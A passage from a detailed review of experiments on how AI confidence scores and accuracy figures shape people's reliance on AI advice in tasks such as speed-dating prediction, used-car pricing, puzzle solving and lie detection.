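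Much of this improvement may have had little to do with the AI. The practice group had seen 20 more profiles with correct answers than the control group, so they may have learned the task itself. Before seeing any advice, they were right on 78% of the profiles, compared with the AI's 75%, and their accuracy was not significantly higher after seeing the advice. Better initial answers also reduce under-reliance as Ma and colleagues measured it, because people who are right at first already agree with correct advice. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

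If participants in the practice group had been equally accurate on both halves of the profiles, they could have used the scores to reach 84% accuracy by following the AI on the high-confidence half and their own predictions on the rest. They may have fallen short because they still misjudged their own accuracy, or because they, like the AI, were less accurate on profiles where the AI's confidence was low. Telling these explanations apart would require data on each participant's accuracy and self-confidence at each level of AI confidence.

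Following whichever side is more confident, the person or the AI, can also cause errors. In Ma and colleagues' third experiment, the practice group made fewer errors than the control group when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Such mismatches occur even with perfect calibration, since one in ten answers marked 90% is wrong. Well-calibrated self-confidence makes people more dependent on the quality of the AI's scores.

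Using an AI may also affect how well people judge their own accuracy. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a weaker link between confidence and accuracy among people who chose to ask for advice. In a second study, merely receiving advice did not have this effect.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes an alternative for the income task: a system that predicts a person's chance of being right on a new profile from their performance on similar ones. However, Ma and colleagues note that some users doubted its estimates of their ability.

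### When more detail only increases agreement

Besides giving a confidence score, an AI can tell people more about a particular piece of advice by showing separate assessments based on different kinds of information. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with 240 people who judged whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 made one assessment of each car from photographs, one from technical details such as mileage, and an overall one from both. Half of the participants saw only the overall assessment, and the other half saw all three. Some participants in each half also received written explanations.

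The extra information showed whether the assessments from the photographs and the technical details agreed, and was not a confidence score. Participants might take agreement as a sign that the overall advice was reliable, but Mishra and colleagues deliberately chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

Participants followed the AI more often when they saw all three assessments, and the increase was similar for right and wrong advice.

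| | Overall advice only | All three assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Followed wrong advice | 58.1% | 64.2% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 10.5 points |

The difference in the last row is a simple measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, and adding confidence did not increase it. People's decisions were about two points more accurate with confidence added, but this gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy can rise even if people don't judge the advice any better, because following an AI more often helps when it is right in three cases out of four. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, the gain would have disappeared.

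The change came entirely from the cars where the two assessments agreed. For these, participants followed right advice 80% of the time, up from 70.8%, but rejected wrong advice only 25% of the time, down from 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation without treating disagreement as a warning. Agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

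Explanations also led people to follow right advice more often (74.6%, against 69.9% without them) and raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant three points or so. But they did not help people reject wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that they helped people tell right from wrong advice. Participants who saw all three assessments with explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

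These results leave open whether people would benefit from a good case-level signal. Agreement between the assessments was unrelated to correctness, so even an ideal decision maker could not have used it to find the AI's mistakes. Participants also never learned the correct answers, and seeing them might have taught participants to ignore agreement. Zhang and colleagues provided both calibrated scores and feedback, and their participants became selective about when to switch. To find out which of these made the difference, Mishra and colleagues' experiment would need two more groups, one for whom agreement predicted correctness and another that received feedback.

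## Speed-dating prediction with accuracy and confidence shown together

Zhang and colleagues' participants always knew how accurate the AI had been, and its calibrated confidence scores were consistent with that record. In practice, confidence scores can conflict with overall accuracy. An AI that was right on 90% of its test cases may display confidence scores around 60%, and one that does little better than a coin toss may display scores above 90%. Two studies of speed-dating prediction, which share an author, examine how people respond to accuracy figures alone and then to accuracy and confidence together.

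### Accuracy figures without confidence scores

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with a total of 3,793 crowdworkers. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. Each profile gave some facts about both people, what the first person valued in a partner, and how that person had rated the date. Participants answered, saw the AI's prediction and could then switch to it, but they never learned which predictions were correct. After 20 profiles they learned how many the AI had got right and how many they had, and then they judged another 20.

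In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some participants read that the AI had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of other profiles, and others received no figure. All of these figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies, all of which made the same predictions on the 40 profiles in the experiment. Those predictions were right for 80% of the profiles in each half.

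Before the feedback, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch rates. People shown a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% generally switched more often than the rest, while those shown 60% or 70% behaved much like those shown no figure. After the feedback, stated accuracy explained 1.4% of the variation. Some participants could earn a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer, but this made no detectable difference.

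In the second experiment, with 757 people, the AI was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 profiles. After a first half with 100% accuracy, participants still switched more often if the stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%. After a first half with 55% accuracy, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect.

The third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared levels of observed accuracy directly. The AI was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 profiles and then made the same predictions for everyone on the last 20. Participants switched more often in the second half if the AI had been more accurate in the first, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

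Yin and colleagues also explored what people compared the AI's observed accuracy with. Someone who gets 70% of the profiles right might read that the AI's stated accuracy is 60% and its observed accuracy is 80%. After this feedback, they should trust the AI less if they compare themselves with the stated figure, and more if they compare themselves with the observed one. People in this position switched to the AI's answer more often after the feedback, by 11 to 15 percentage points. The pattern did not hold when the AI's observed accuracy was 55% and its stated accuracy was 90%, as even people who had done worse than the AI did not follow it significantly more.

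In the first experiment, most people would have been more accurate if they had switched to the AI's answer more often. Only 3.4% of participants were at least as accurate as the AI on the first 20 profiles, yet participants in every group kept their own answers in more than 40% of disagreements. However, Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the AI, not whether they followed it when it was right.

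People may also understand an accuracy figure and still rely too little on the AI. In two loan-prediction studies by He and Buijsman, analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand, but this did not lead to appropriate reliance, possibly because participants overestimated their own ability.

### A stated accuracy of 76%

In a more recent experiment, people seem to have underused a good AI's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 master's students that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. The students were right on 37.0% of the problems before seeing the AI's answers and on only 49.8% afterwards. The problems were RAVEN puzzles, which involve working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes, so the result is weak evidence about speed dating.

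The gap between 76% and 50% is also misleading. The 76% figure combines results from two models. DCNet, a neural network for these puzzles, was right on 87.9% of its test data, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, solved ten of 16 puzzles. Each block of puzzles ended once the student and the AI had disagreed four times, and the detailed analysis covers 206 such disagreements. An AI is usually less accurate on disagreements than overall, because disagreements exclude the easy cases that both the person and the AI get right.

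The percentages that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, so students who always switched to its answer would have been right in 52% of them. The students were actually right in half of these cases after seeing the AI's answer. They adopted it 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident. All of them saw the 76% figure, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

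### Both indicators on every screen

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, returned to the speed-dating task and showed 1,224 crowdworkers both confidence scores and accuracy figures. Much as before, participants worked through 20 profiles, saw a summary of how they and the AI had done, and then worked through 20 more. Each of the model's predictions now came with a confidence score between 0 and 1, described on screen as the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was correct. The screen also showed the model's stated accuracy and, in the second phase, its observed accuracy.

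The experiment had eight groups of 138 to 163 people. Stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, observed accuracy in the first phase was 55% or 95%, and the confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. Rechkemmer and Yin trained four models of different types, one for each combination of observed accuracy and confidence range. Each model served two groups, which differed only in the stated accuracy they read.

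| Model | Confidence scores | Right in first phase | Right in second phase | Correlation of score with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.5–0.8 | 55% | 80% | 0.254 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.8–1 | 55% | 80% | 0.175 |
| Random forest | 0.5–0.8 | 95% | 80% | 0.281 |
| Neural network | 0.8–1 | 95% | 80% | 0.643 |

In the first phase, the two models that were right on 55% of the profiles gave the same answers as each other, and so did the two that were right on 95%. In the second phase, all four models gave the same answers. Rechkemmer and Yin could therefore compare high and low confidence scores attached to the same advice.

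The experiment measured trust in four ways. The first two were the agreement rate and the switch rate. For the third, belief, participants estimated after each final answer how likely the AI's prediction was to be correct. For the fourth, they looked back at the end of the experiment and rated their trust in the AI during each phase from 1 to 10.

### Higher confidence changed beliefs more than decisions

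The table shows Rechkemmer and Yin's reported effects as Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Figures in italics have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

| Comparison | Belief | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Self-reported trust |
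|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase, AI right on 55%** | | | | |
| Higher confidence | 0.72 | *0.12* | *0.15* | *0.00* |
| Higher stated accuracy | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| **First phase, AI right on 95%** | | | | |
| Higher confidence | 0.47 | *0.16* | *0.06* | *0.01* |
| Higher stated accuracy | 0.29 | *0.15* | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| **Second phase** | | | | |
| Higher confidence | 0.56 | *0.06* | *0.04* | *0.02* |
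| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | *0.10* |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Participants who saw higher confidence scores thought the predictions were more likely to be correct. The effect was 0.72, or 7.2 percentage points, which is modest given that the midpoints of the two score ranges are 25 points apart. But these participants did not reliably switch more often, and they did not say they trusted the AI more.

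Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching. In the first phase, an effect of 0.17 corresponded to 5.5 percentage points in the switch rate. If people varied as much in the second phase, the effect of 0.75 for observed accuracy amounts to about 24 points. The interval for the effect of confidence scores runs from −0.08 to 0.15, so higher scores are unlikely to have raised the switch rate by more than about five points. Observed accuracy also differed more between groups (40 points) than stated accuracy (30) or confidence (roughly 25), but not by enough to explain its larger effect.

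The first phase gives a less clear result. With the less accurate AI, confidence and stated accuracy had almost equal effects on switching, at 0.15 and 0.17, with one just reaching the usual cut-off for statistical significance and the other just missing it. With the more accurate AI, stated accuracy clearly affected switching and confidence did not. The effect of confidence on the agreement rate was similar for both AIs, and combining the two estimates gives about 0.14, with an interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.25. People therefore probably agreed slightly more often with a generally confident AI before they knew its record on the task.

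Higher confidence raised belief more when stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, although this difference was uncertain for the less accurate AI in the first phase. Participants may find a confidence score of 0.9 more believable from an AI with a good test record. In the second phase, higher stated accuracy raised switching and self-reported trust only if observed accuracy was also high, which matches Yin and colleagues' second experiment. Rechkemmer and Yin found no sign that the effect of confidence on switching depended on observed accuracy.

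Switching to the AI's prediction more often was generally useful in the second phase. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles, while participants were right on 62.8% before seeing its predictions. Someone who switched in an extra 24% of disagreements, chosen arbitrarily, would gain about four points of accuracy. In the first phase, the AI was less accurate and participants were already right on 53.6% of the profiles, so even always switching would have gained only about one point. Rechkemmer and Yin do not report how accurate the final answers were.

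### Why accuracy may have counted for more

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. Stated accuracy comes from a test, and observed accuracy comes from predictions the participant has just seen. A confidence score is only the model's estimate of the chance that its prediction is correct, so people may give it less weight, especially once they know how the AI has performed.

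This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would show two groups the same number, telling one group that it was a measured result and the other that it was the model's estimate. Observed accuracy may also have mattered so much because the feedback screen told participants their own accuracy as well as the AI's. Some learned that the AI had done about as well as they had, and others that it had done around 40 percentage points better. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that people make this comparison, which a confidence score does not provide.

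The effect on belief needs a separate explanation. Rechkemmer and Yin point out that participants rated their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score. Participants may have started from the number on the screen and adjusted it, which psychologists call anchoring. If so, the belief ratings exaggerate how much the scores convinced them.

The paper also suggests that people switch only when their belief passes some threshold, so a rise that falls short of it has no effect on their decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the second phase, when observed accuracy raised belief less than confidence did (0.45 against 0.56) but affected switching far more.

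Rechkemmer and Yin also worry that people relied too much on observed accuracy, since it came from only 20 profiles. This is a real danger for an AI with a middling record, but in the groups where stated and observed accuracy conflicted, chance could hardly explain the difference. An AI with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer of 20 profiles right about once in 17,000 tries, and one with a true accuracy of 60% would get 19 or more right about once in 1,900. Participants in these groups had good reason to think the stated figure did not apply to the profiles they were seeing. They could not know that Rechkemmer and Yin had chosen the profiles so that every AI would be right on 80% in the second phase.

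### The level of the scores and their variation between cases

A confidence score contains two kinds of information. If $c_i$ is the score on case $i$ and $\bar{c}$ is the AI's average score, then

$$c_i = \bar{c} + (c_i - \bar{c})$$

The first term is the AI's general *confidence level*, which estimates how often the AI is right overall and so gives the same kind of information as an accuracy figure. Selective reliance depends on the second term, the *case-to-case variation*, which indicates whether the AI is more or less likely than usual to be right on this case.

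Rechkemmer and Yin showed one group an AI with generally high confidence scores and another group an AI with generally low ones. People who already have a measured accuracy figure have little need for a second, less reliable estimate of the same thing. In the second phase, participants also lost nothing by ignoring whether the scores were generally high or low, because the same 80% of predictions were right in every group. The low scores, all between 0.5 and 0.8, were therefore underconfident, and the high scores, all between 0.8 and 1, were overconfident.

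The experiment does not show whether participants used the variation in confidence scores, because Rechkemmer and Yin averaged each measure over the 20 profiles in a phase. In the worked example in the first section, two people both switch in 43% of disagreements, but the one who uses calibrated scores to decide when to switch is right 80% of the time, and the one who switches arbitrarily is right 69% of the time. If people in both confidence groups had followed their AI's higher-confidence predictions and ignored its lower-confidence ones, the two groups could have had equal switch rates, and the reported effect of confidence would then have been zero.

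For the same reason, the lack of an effect in the second phase does not prove that people ignored the scores. A participant who had seen scores of around 0.9 and then learned that the AI was right on 55% of the profiles could conclude that its scores were too high. One who had seen scores of around 0.65 and then learned that the AI was right on 95% could conclude that they were too low. If both corrected for this, the overall level of the scores would no longer affect how often they switched, though they might still switch more on an AI's higher scores. Rechkemmer and Yin mention such an adjustment as a possibility. Belief ratings still rose with confidence in the second phase, which suggests that any correction was incomplete.

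The variation in scores was also more useful in some groups than in others. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.643 for the neural network but 0.175 for naive Bayes. Over 40 profiles, it was statistically significant only for the neural network. If the scores had followed a bell-shaped distribution, these correlations would correspond to AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.61. Participants with the neural network could in principle have used its scores to find several of its mistakes, but those with naive Bayes could have gained little from studying its scores closely.

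Two other features of the display made the variation in scores hard to use. Each participant saw scores within a range of 20 or 30 points, and even the neural network's least certain predictions scored at least 0.8. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, so they could not tell whether predictions with higher scores were right more often.

### Comparison with the income experiment

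The result appears to conflict with the income experiment, where Zhang and colleagues found that people who saw confidence scores switched more often when the score was above 80%. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that confidence may have had more influence in earlier studies because it was the only performance information people had. This cannot explain the apparent conflict with the income experiment, because its participants also had accuracy information.

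Most of the conflict between these results comes from the studies' different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared cases where one AI gave high scores with cases where it gave low ones, while Rechkemmer and Yin compared an AI whose scores were generally high with one whose scores were generally low. People can respond strongly to differences in scores between cases and hardly at all to the overall level of the scores.

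The small effect of the level is still surprising, because the two ranges of scores in the speed-dating experiment meet at 80%, where people in the income experiment began to switch more. If scores above 80% were persuasive in themselves, participants who saw only such scores should have switched much more often. Perhaps people judge a score against the others they have seen, so a score of 90% would stand out when others are near 50% but not when all are above 80%. The income experiment also gave people calibrated scores and feedback on every case. Any of these differences could have contributed.

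All of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw both indicators, so the experiment can't show whether adding confidence to accuracy improves decisions, or whether adding accuracy to confidence does. Testing this would have required one group that saw only accuracy and another that saw only confidence. A further group, with confidence scores across the whole range from 0.5 to 1, would have shown whether the experiment missed an effect because its ranges were narrow.

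An analyst could also use the existing data to check whether people were more likely to switch on a profile when their own AI gave it one of its higher scores. In the second phase, all the participants saw the same predictions on the same profiles, but the four models may have ranked those profiles differently. If they did, this check would separate the influence of the score from the influence of how easy the case looked.

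### Answer probabilities that vary between puzzles

Cohen and colleagues' later studies provide some evidence on scores that vary from case to case. In the first, 100 students in five groups each attempted ten RAVEN puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. Another saw only the AI's answer, and a third also saw the probability that DCNet assigned to each of the eight possible answers. The other two groups each saw the AI's answer with a different kind of explanation. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

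The students who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, the highest of the four groups with AI help. The lowest of the four was right 53.5% of the time, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only 20 students, so the study could have missed a useful gain. The comparison is also imperfect because half of the predictions in the answer-only group came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

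The students seem not to have used all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the same students' answers. It accepted the AI's answer when that answer's probability was more than ten points above the second most likely answer's, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy to 69.5%. They set the ten-point margin before looking at the students' results. But there were only ten puzzles, so the figure could be quite different on another set.

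In another study, 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. Those who saw its probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. Cohen and colleagues note that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its scores were a poor guide to which answers to reject.

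## Lie detection with confidence scores unrelated to correctness

Lie detection differs from income or speed-dating prediction in two ways. People do little better than chance at it, so their own judgment is little help when they reject an AI's advice, and one of the two possible answers is an accusation of lying. One experiment on this task gave participants the AI's overall accuracy without confidence scores. Another provided both, but assigned the confidence scores at random.

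### Hotel reviews with a stated accuracy

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked groups of 80 crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The dataset held 800 real reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 that other crowdworkers had made up. A simple classifier based on the words in each review was right on 87% of the 320 reviews set aside for testing.

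People working alone were right 51.1% of the time. Those who saw the AI's prediction were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also read that the AI had "an accuracy of approximately 87%" were right 74.6% of the time. Stating the accuracy added almost 13 points. Always following the AI would have added another 12.

Lai and Tan told other groups, falsely, that the same AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even when the stated figure was 50%, no better than chance, participants followed the AI more often and were more accurate than those who saw no figure. They seem to have taken the figure partly as a general endorsement of the AI. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement with the AI fell by about ten points and accuracy by about seven. This group was then statistically indistinguishable from the one that saw no figure. Zhang and colleagues' interface used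 the same kind of wording for its confidence scores.

Irrelevant detail also increased agreement with the AI. Participants who saw the prediction with the ten most influential words of the review highlighted agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews. Those who saw random words highlighted agreed on 73.4%, still significantly more than those who saw the prediction alone.

### Why accepting more advice paid off

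Zhang and colleagues argue that these additions did not help people judge when to trust the AI, because they raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions alike. Decisions improved anyway because the AI was so much better than the participants. If a person replaces their own answer with the AI's on an arbitrary share $s$ of all cases, their accuracy changes by

$$s \times (\text{AI's accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy})$$

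If the AI is right 87% of the time and people are right 51% of the time, handing the AI an extra tenth of the cases raises accuracy by 3.6 points. In the income experiment, where the figures were 75% and 65%, the gain is one point. If the AI were right 54% of the time, the crowdworkers with 51% accuracy would gain 0.3 points. A person who is more accurate than the AI loses accuracy by handing over cases. The groups given false figures benefited only because the AI was actually right on 87% of the reviews.

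*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the best and worst accuracy possible at a given agreement rate, and shows that the rate alone is a poor measure of accuracy. The participants who saw influential words overrode the AI on 21.3% of reviews. At that rate, they would have been right on about 92% of reviews if they had overridden all the AI's mistakes, about 66% if they had overridden only correct predictions, and 71.2% if they had overridden at random. They were right on 72.5%. These figures imply that they followed roughly 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones.

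Lai and Tan are more optimistic than Zhang and colleagues. In all five groups they compared, participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was significant in two groups, including the one told the true accuracy (p < .001). People can accept more predictions of both kinds and still have some ability to tell them apart. But most of the benefit came from following a good AI more often, which Raees and Papangelis would not count as appropriate reliance. No group saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

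### Reluctance to accuse

People may also reject a lie detector's advice because they don't want to accuse anyone. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) let people overrule or adjust the output of a classifier that was right 69% of the time. The combined judgements were no better than chance. Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute people's poor performance to truth bias, a tendency to judge statements as true.

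von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, measured this reluctance with money at stake. Each of 2,040 participants judged one statement about somebody's weekend plans and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Participants knew that half of the statements in the dataset were lies, yet those who worked alone accused only 19% of the writers.

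Another group saw the verdicts of an algorithm that was right on 67% of the statements, but was given neither that figure nor a confidence score. These participants accused the writer in 40% of the cases the algorithm classified as lies and 13% of those it classified as true. Their accuracy was 56%, compared with 46% for people working alone. Among participants who could pay £0.05 for the verdict, about a third did so, and they accused the writer in 85% of the cases the algorithm classified as lies. People who choose to consult a lie detector may be more inclined to believe it.

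### Ten statements and a fictitious AI

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2026), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, added both kinds of performance information. Their participants read personal accounts of surgery, car accidents or missed work deadlines and judged whether each was truthful. A note explained why the writer might have lied, for example to get more money from an insurer. The accounts came from a set of 203 truthful and 203 deceptive ones.

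Loconte and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a fictitious AI, with accuracy set at 54% or 89%. Each participant judged ten statements, two at each of five levels of AI confidence. The AI's verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and its distance from the midpoint showed the AI's confidence. "Indecisive" verdicts were less than 10 points from the midpoint, and "very confident" ones were at least 40. Participants answered on an identical slider, which started at 0.

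Loconte and colleagues recruited 493 people and kept 373 in the analysis. They excluded 66 who failed to set two sliders as instructed, 52 who afterwards could not pick out the AI's accuracy from six options, and two who kept giving identical answers. The remaining participants therefore knew the accuracy figure.

To make confidence uninformative, the program paired confidence levels with statements at random. When the AI was meant to be wrong, the program flipped the score to the other side of the midpoint but left its distance from the midpoint random. An 89%-accurate AI was therefore expected to be right 89% of the time, whether its verdict was indecisive or very confident.

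The reported results fit this design. Loconte and colleagues measured how well the AI's scores separated truthful statements from lies using the AUC, which here is the probability that a random truthful statement scored higher than a random lie. The AUC in the first section instead compares the AI's correct answers with its wrong ones. If the strength of the scores carries no information, the AUC here should equal the AI's accuracy, 0.54 or 0.89. The measured values were 0.54 and 0.90.

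### Greater distance from confident verdicts

Before collecting data, Loconte and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that participants would stay closer to the accurate AI when it was confident, while the inaccurate AI's confidence would have no effect. They subtracted the AI's score from each participant's answer, so a positive difference means the participant judged the statement more truthful than the AI did. They counted results as significant at p < .01.

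Participants stayed closer to the accurate AI than to the inaccurate one. When the AI's verdict was "lie", they moved 17.0 points towards "truth" with the accurate AI and 21.8 with the inaccurate one. When the verdict was "truth", they moved 2.7 points towards "lie" with the accurate AI and 7.8 with the inaccurate one. The interaction between accuracy and verdict was significant, F(1, 3426) = 41.2, p < .001.

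Confidence did not have the effect that Loconte and colleagues had predicted. The more confident the AI was, the further participants' answers were from its score, in opposite directions for the two verdicts, F(4, 3426) = 143.6, p < .001. A three-way interaction between accuracy, confidence and verdict was also significant, F(4, 3426) = 4.18, but was no longer significant when they put the excluded participants back in.

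A further analysis measured only the size of the difference, regardless of direction. For lie verdicts, the difference was 13 points larger when the AI was very confident than when it was indecisive, but it did not change reliably for truth verdicts. For the inaccurate AI, the difference was 8 to 11 points larger for very confident verdicts than for other verdicts. For the accurate AI, it did not change significantly across confidence levels, so the predicted decrease did not appear.

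Participants did not significantly outperform either AI at telling truths from lies. With the accurate AI, their answers had an AUC of 0.76, well below the AI's 0.90 (z = −12.4, p < .001). With the inaccurate AI, their AUC was 0.57, not significantly above the AI's 0.54 (p = .06). Nobody worked without an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much the advice helped. If these participants would have been as close to chance on their own as those in other studies, the accurate AI helped them considerably, even though they didn't make full use of its advice.

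### What distance from the AI measures

Loconte and colleagues conclude that people tend to reject confident verdicts, especially accusations. But on this slider, answers can end up further from extreme scores even when people find confidence persuasive. Suppose a participant's answer $h$ depends on the AI's score $x$ as

$$h = a + bx$$

where $a$ is a general lean towards "true" or "lie" and $b$ is the weight given to the score. The difference between the answer and the score is then

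$$h - x = a - (1-b)x$$

Whenever $b$ is below 1, a more extreme score pulls this difference further away from the AI's verdict. A participant who moves halfway towards every score ($b$ = 0.5, with no lean) ends up 2.5 points from a score of 5 and 22.5 points from a score of 45. Greater confidence pushes people away only if $b$ is negative. Even someone who set the slider at random would be 25 points from a score of 0 and 45 points from a score of 45 on average, because an extreme score leaves more room on one side.

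The paper's supplement gives the average difference for each combination of accuracy, verdict and confidence. Adding these differences to the midpoint of each range of AI scores gives an estimate of the answers, where a negative number means "lie".

| AI's confidence (typical distance from midpoint) | Lie verdict, 54% AI | Lie verdict, 89% AI | Truth verdict, 54% AI | Truth verdict, 89% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
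| Indecisive (5) | +1 | +3 | +11 | +13 |
| Poorly confident (14.5) | +1 | −3 | +15 | +19 |
| Moderately confident (24.5) | −3 | −10 | +14 | +21 |
| Confident (34.5) | −7 | −9 | +22 | +26 |
| Very confident (45) | −6 | −19 | +22 | +30 |

Participants generally moved their answers toward the AI's verdict as its confidence rose, and moved them more when they knew the AI was accurate. Between the lowest and highest confidence levels, the AI's score changed by 40 points, while participants' answers changed by 17 to 22 points with the accurate AI and by 6 to 11 with the inaccurate one. This pattern is close to what Loconte and colleagues predicted, although their measure of distance does not show it.

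Most participants did not react against confident accusations, though averages could conceal a minority who did. When the accurate AI was very confident that a statement was a lie, its score was −40 or lower, and half of the answers were at most 20 points higher. At least half were therefore at −20 or below, firmly on the "lie" side. When its accusations were indecisive, answers clustered around the midpoint. If rejecting a verdict means answering on the other side of the midpoint, participants probably rejected confident accusations less often than indecisive ones. The paper does not report how often participants crossed the midpoint, which would settle the question.

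### Whether participants should have ignored the scores

Since the confidence scores were random, the ideal participant would have ignored them and relied on the AI's verdict and stated accuracy. Participants answered on a slider where 0 meant a 50% chance of truth and +50 meant certainty. Someone with no knowledge of their own should have answered +39 or −39 to every verdict from the 89%-accurate AI, and +4 or −4 to every verdict from the 54%-accurate one.

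By this standard, participants were right to stay far from the inaccurate AI's confident verdicts. An answer of −4 is 41 points from a score of −45, and their answers were on average 39.5 points away. They made more serious mistakes with the accurate AI. An answer of −39 was justified for both its very confident and its indecisive accusations, but participants' answers averaged −19 for the very confident ones and +3 for the indecisive ones. They gave too little weight to all its accusations, especially the indecisive ones.

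People can therefore do worse by taking random scores at face value than by ignoring them. Suppose a participant believes they can spot lies 70% of the time but is only guessing. They follow the accurate AI only when its score indicates at least a 70% chance that it is right, which covers the top three confidence levels, and judge the other statements themselves. They will be right on about 73% of the statements, compared with 89% if they always followed the AI's verdict. In the worked example in the first section, the person also did worse with random scores than they would have with an overall accuracy figure.

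Participants could hardly have discovered that the scores were random. They got no feedback on which verdicts were right, and even with feedback, two statements at each confidence level would have been far too few. Read as probabilities, the scores averaged about 75%, too high for an AI that is right 54% of the time and too low for one that is right 89% of the time. Participants could have noticed this general bias by comparing the scores with the accuracy figure, but they could not have learned from the comparison that the scores were random. It was therefore reasonable for them to give the scores some weight, even though the scores were unrelated to correctness.

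### Self-belief, presumed honesty and the cost of accusing

Loconte and colleagues offer several explanations for the distance between participants' answers and the AI's scores. One is that people overestimate human skill at detecting lies. Participants who thought they had outperformed the AI gave answers further from its scores (a correlation of 0.34). Even those with the accurate AI rated themselves slightly above the midpoint of a scale from "algorithm's performance is better" to "my performance is better". But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated themselves highly because they had disagreed with the AI so often. Overestimating human skill also doesn't explain why distance should increase with confidence, unless overconfident people give the AI's scores less weight.

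Another explanation comes from truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until they have a strong reason for suspicion. Participants' answers did lean towards "true". They differed from lie verdicts by 19.4 points towards "true" and from truth verdicts by 5.3 points towards "lie", which averages to a lean of about seven points towards "true".

The lean towards "true" was about the same at every confidence level. Loconte and colleagues found no main effect of confidence on the signed difference, F(4, 180) = 0.46. If people had especially resisted confident accusations, the lean should have grown with confidence. A constant lean also explains why the size of the difference increased only for lie verdicts. For lie verdicts, the lean and the tendency to give scores too little weight both move the answer away from the AI's, while for truth verdicts they work in opposite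 directions and partly cancel out.

The social consequences of accusing someone could produce the same tendency, but this experiment tested that only weakly because participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and nobody told them that an accusation would hurt the writer. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, where an accusation could hurt the writer, participants still accused more often when they saw the algorithm's verdict than when they worked alone. Loconte and colleagues suggest that information about accuracy and confidence can discourage people from blindly following accusations, but they had no group without this information. A test would need to compare a group that saw only verdicts with one that also saw the accuracy figure. A third group, with confidence scores that did indicate when the AI was right, would show whether people can use such scores to decide whom to accuse.

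## City photographs with overconfident and underconfident scores

Loconte and colleagues' participants had no way of learning that the AI's confidence scores were random. A general bias, with scores too high or too low on average, should be easier to notice and correct. Li, Yang, Zhang and Lee (2024) examined this in two online experiments with 126 people each. In the first, participants had to find the bias for themselves, while in the second, the researchers told participants about it before they started.

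The preprint's title and content changed between versions. The numbers below come from an early version, which calls the disclosure "trust calibration support". The abstract of a later version describes the same pattern of results.

### One level of accuracy, three levels of confidence

Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People without AI help were right on 65.1% of the photographs. In the experiments, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The confidence appeared as a percentage and as a pointer on a colored bar.

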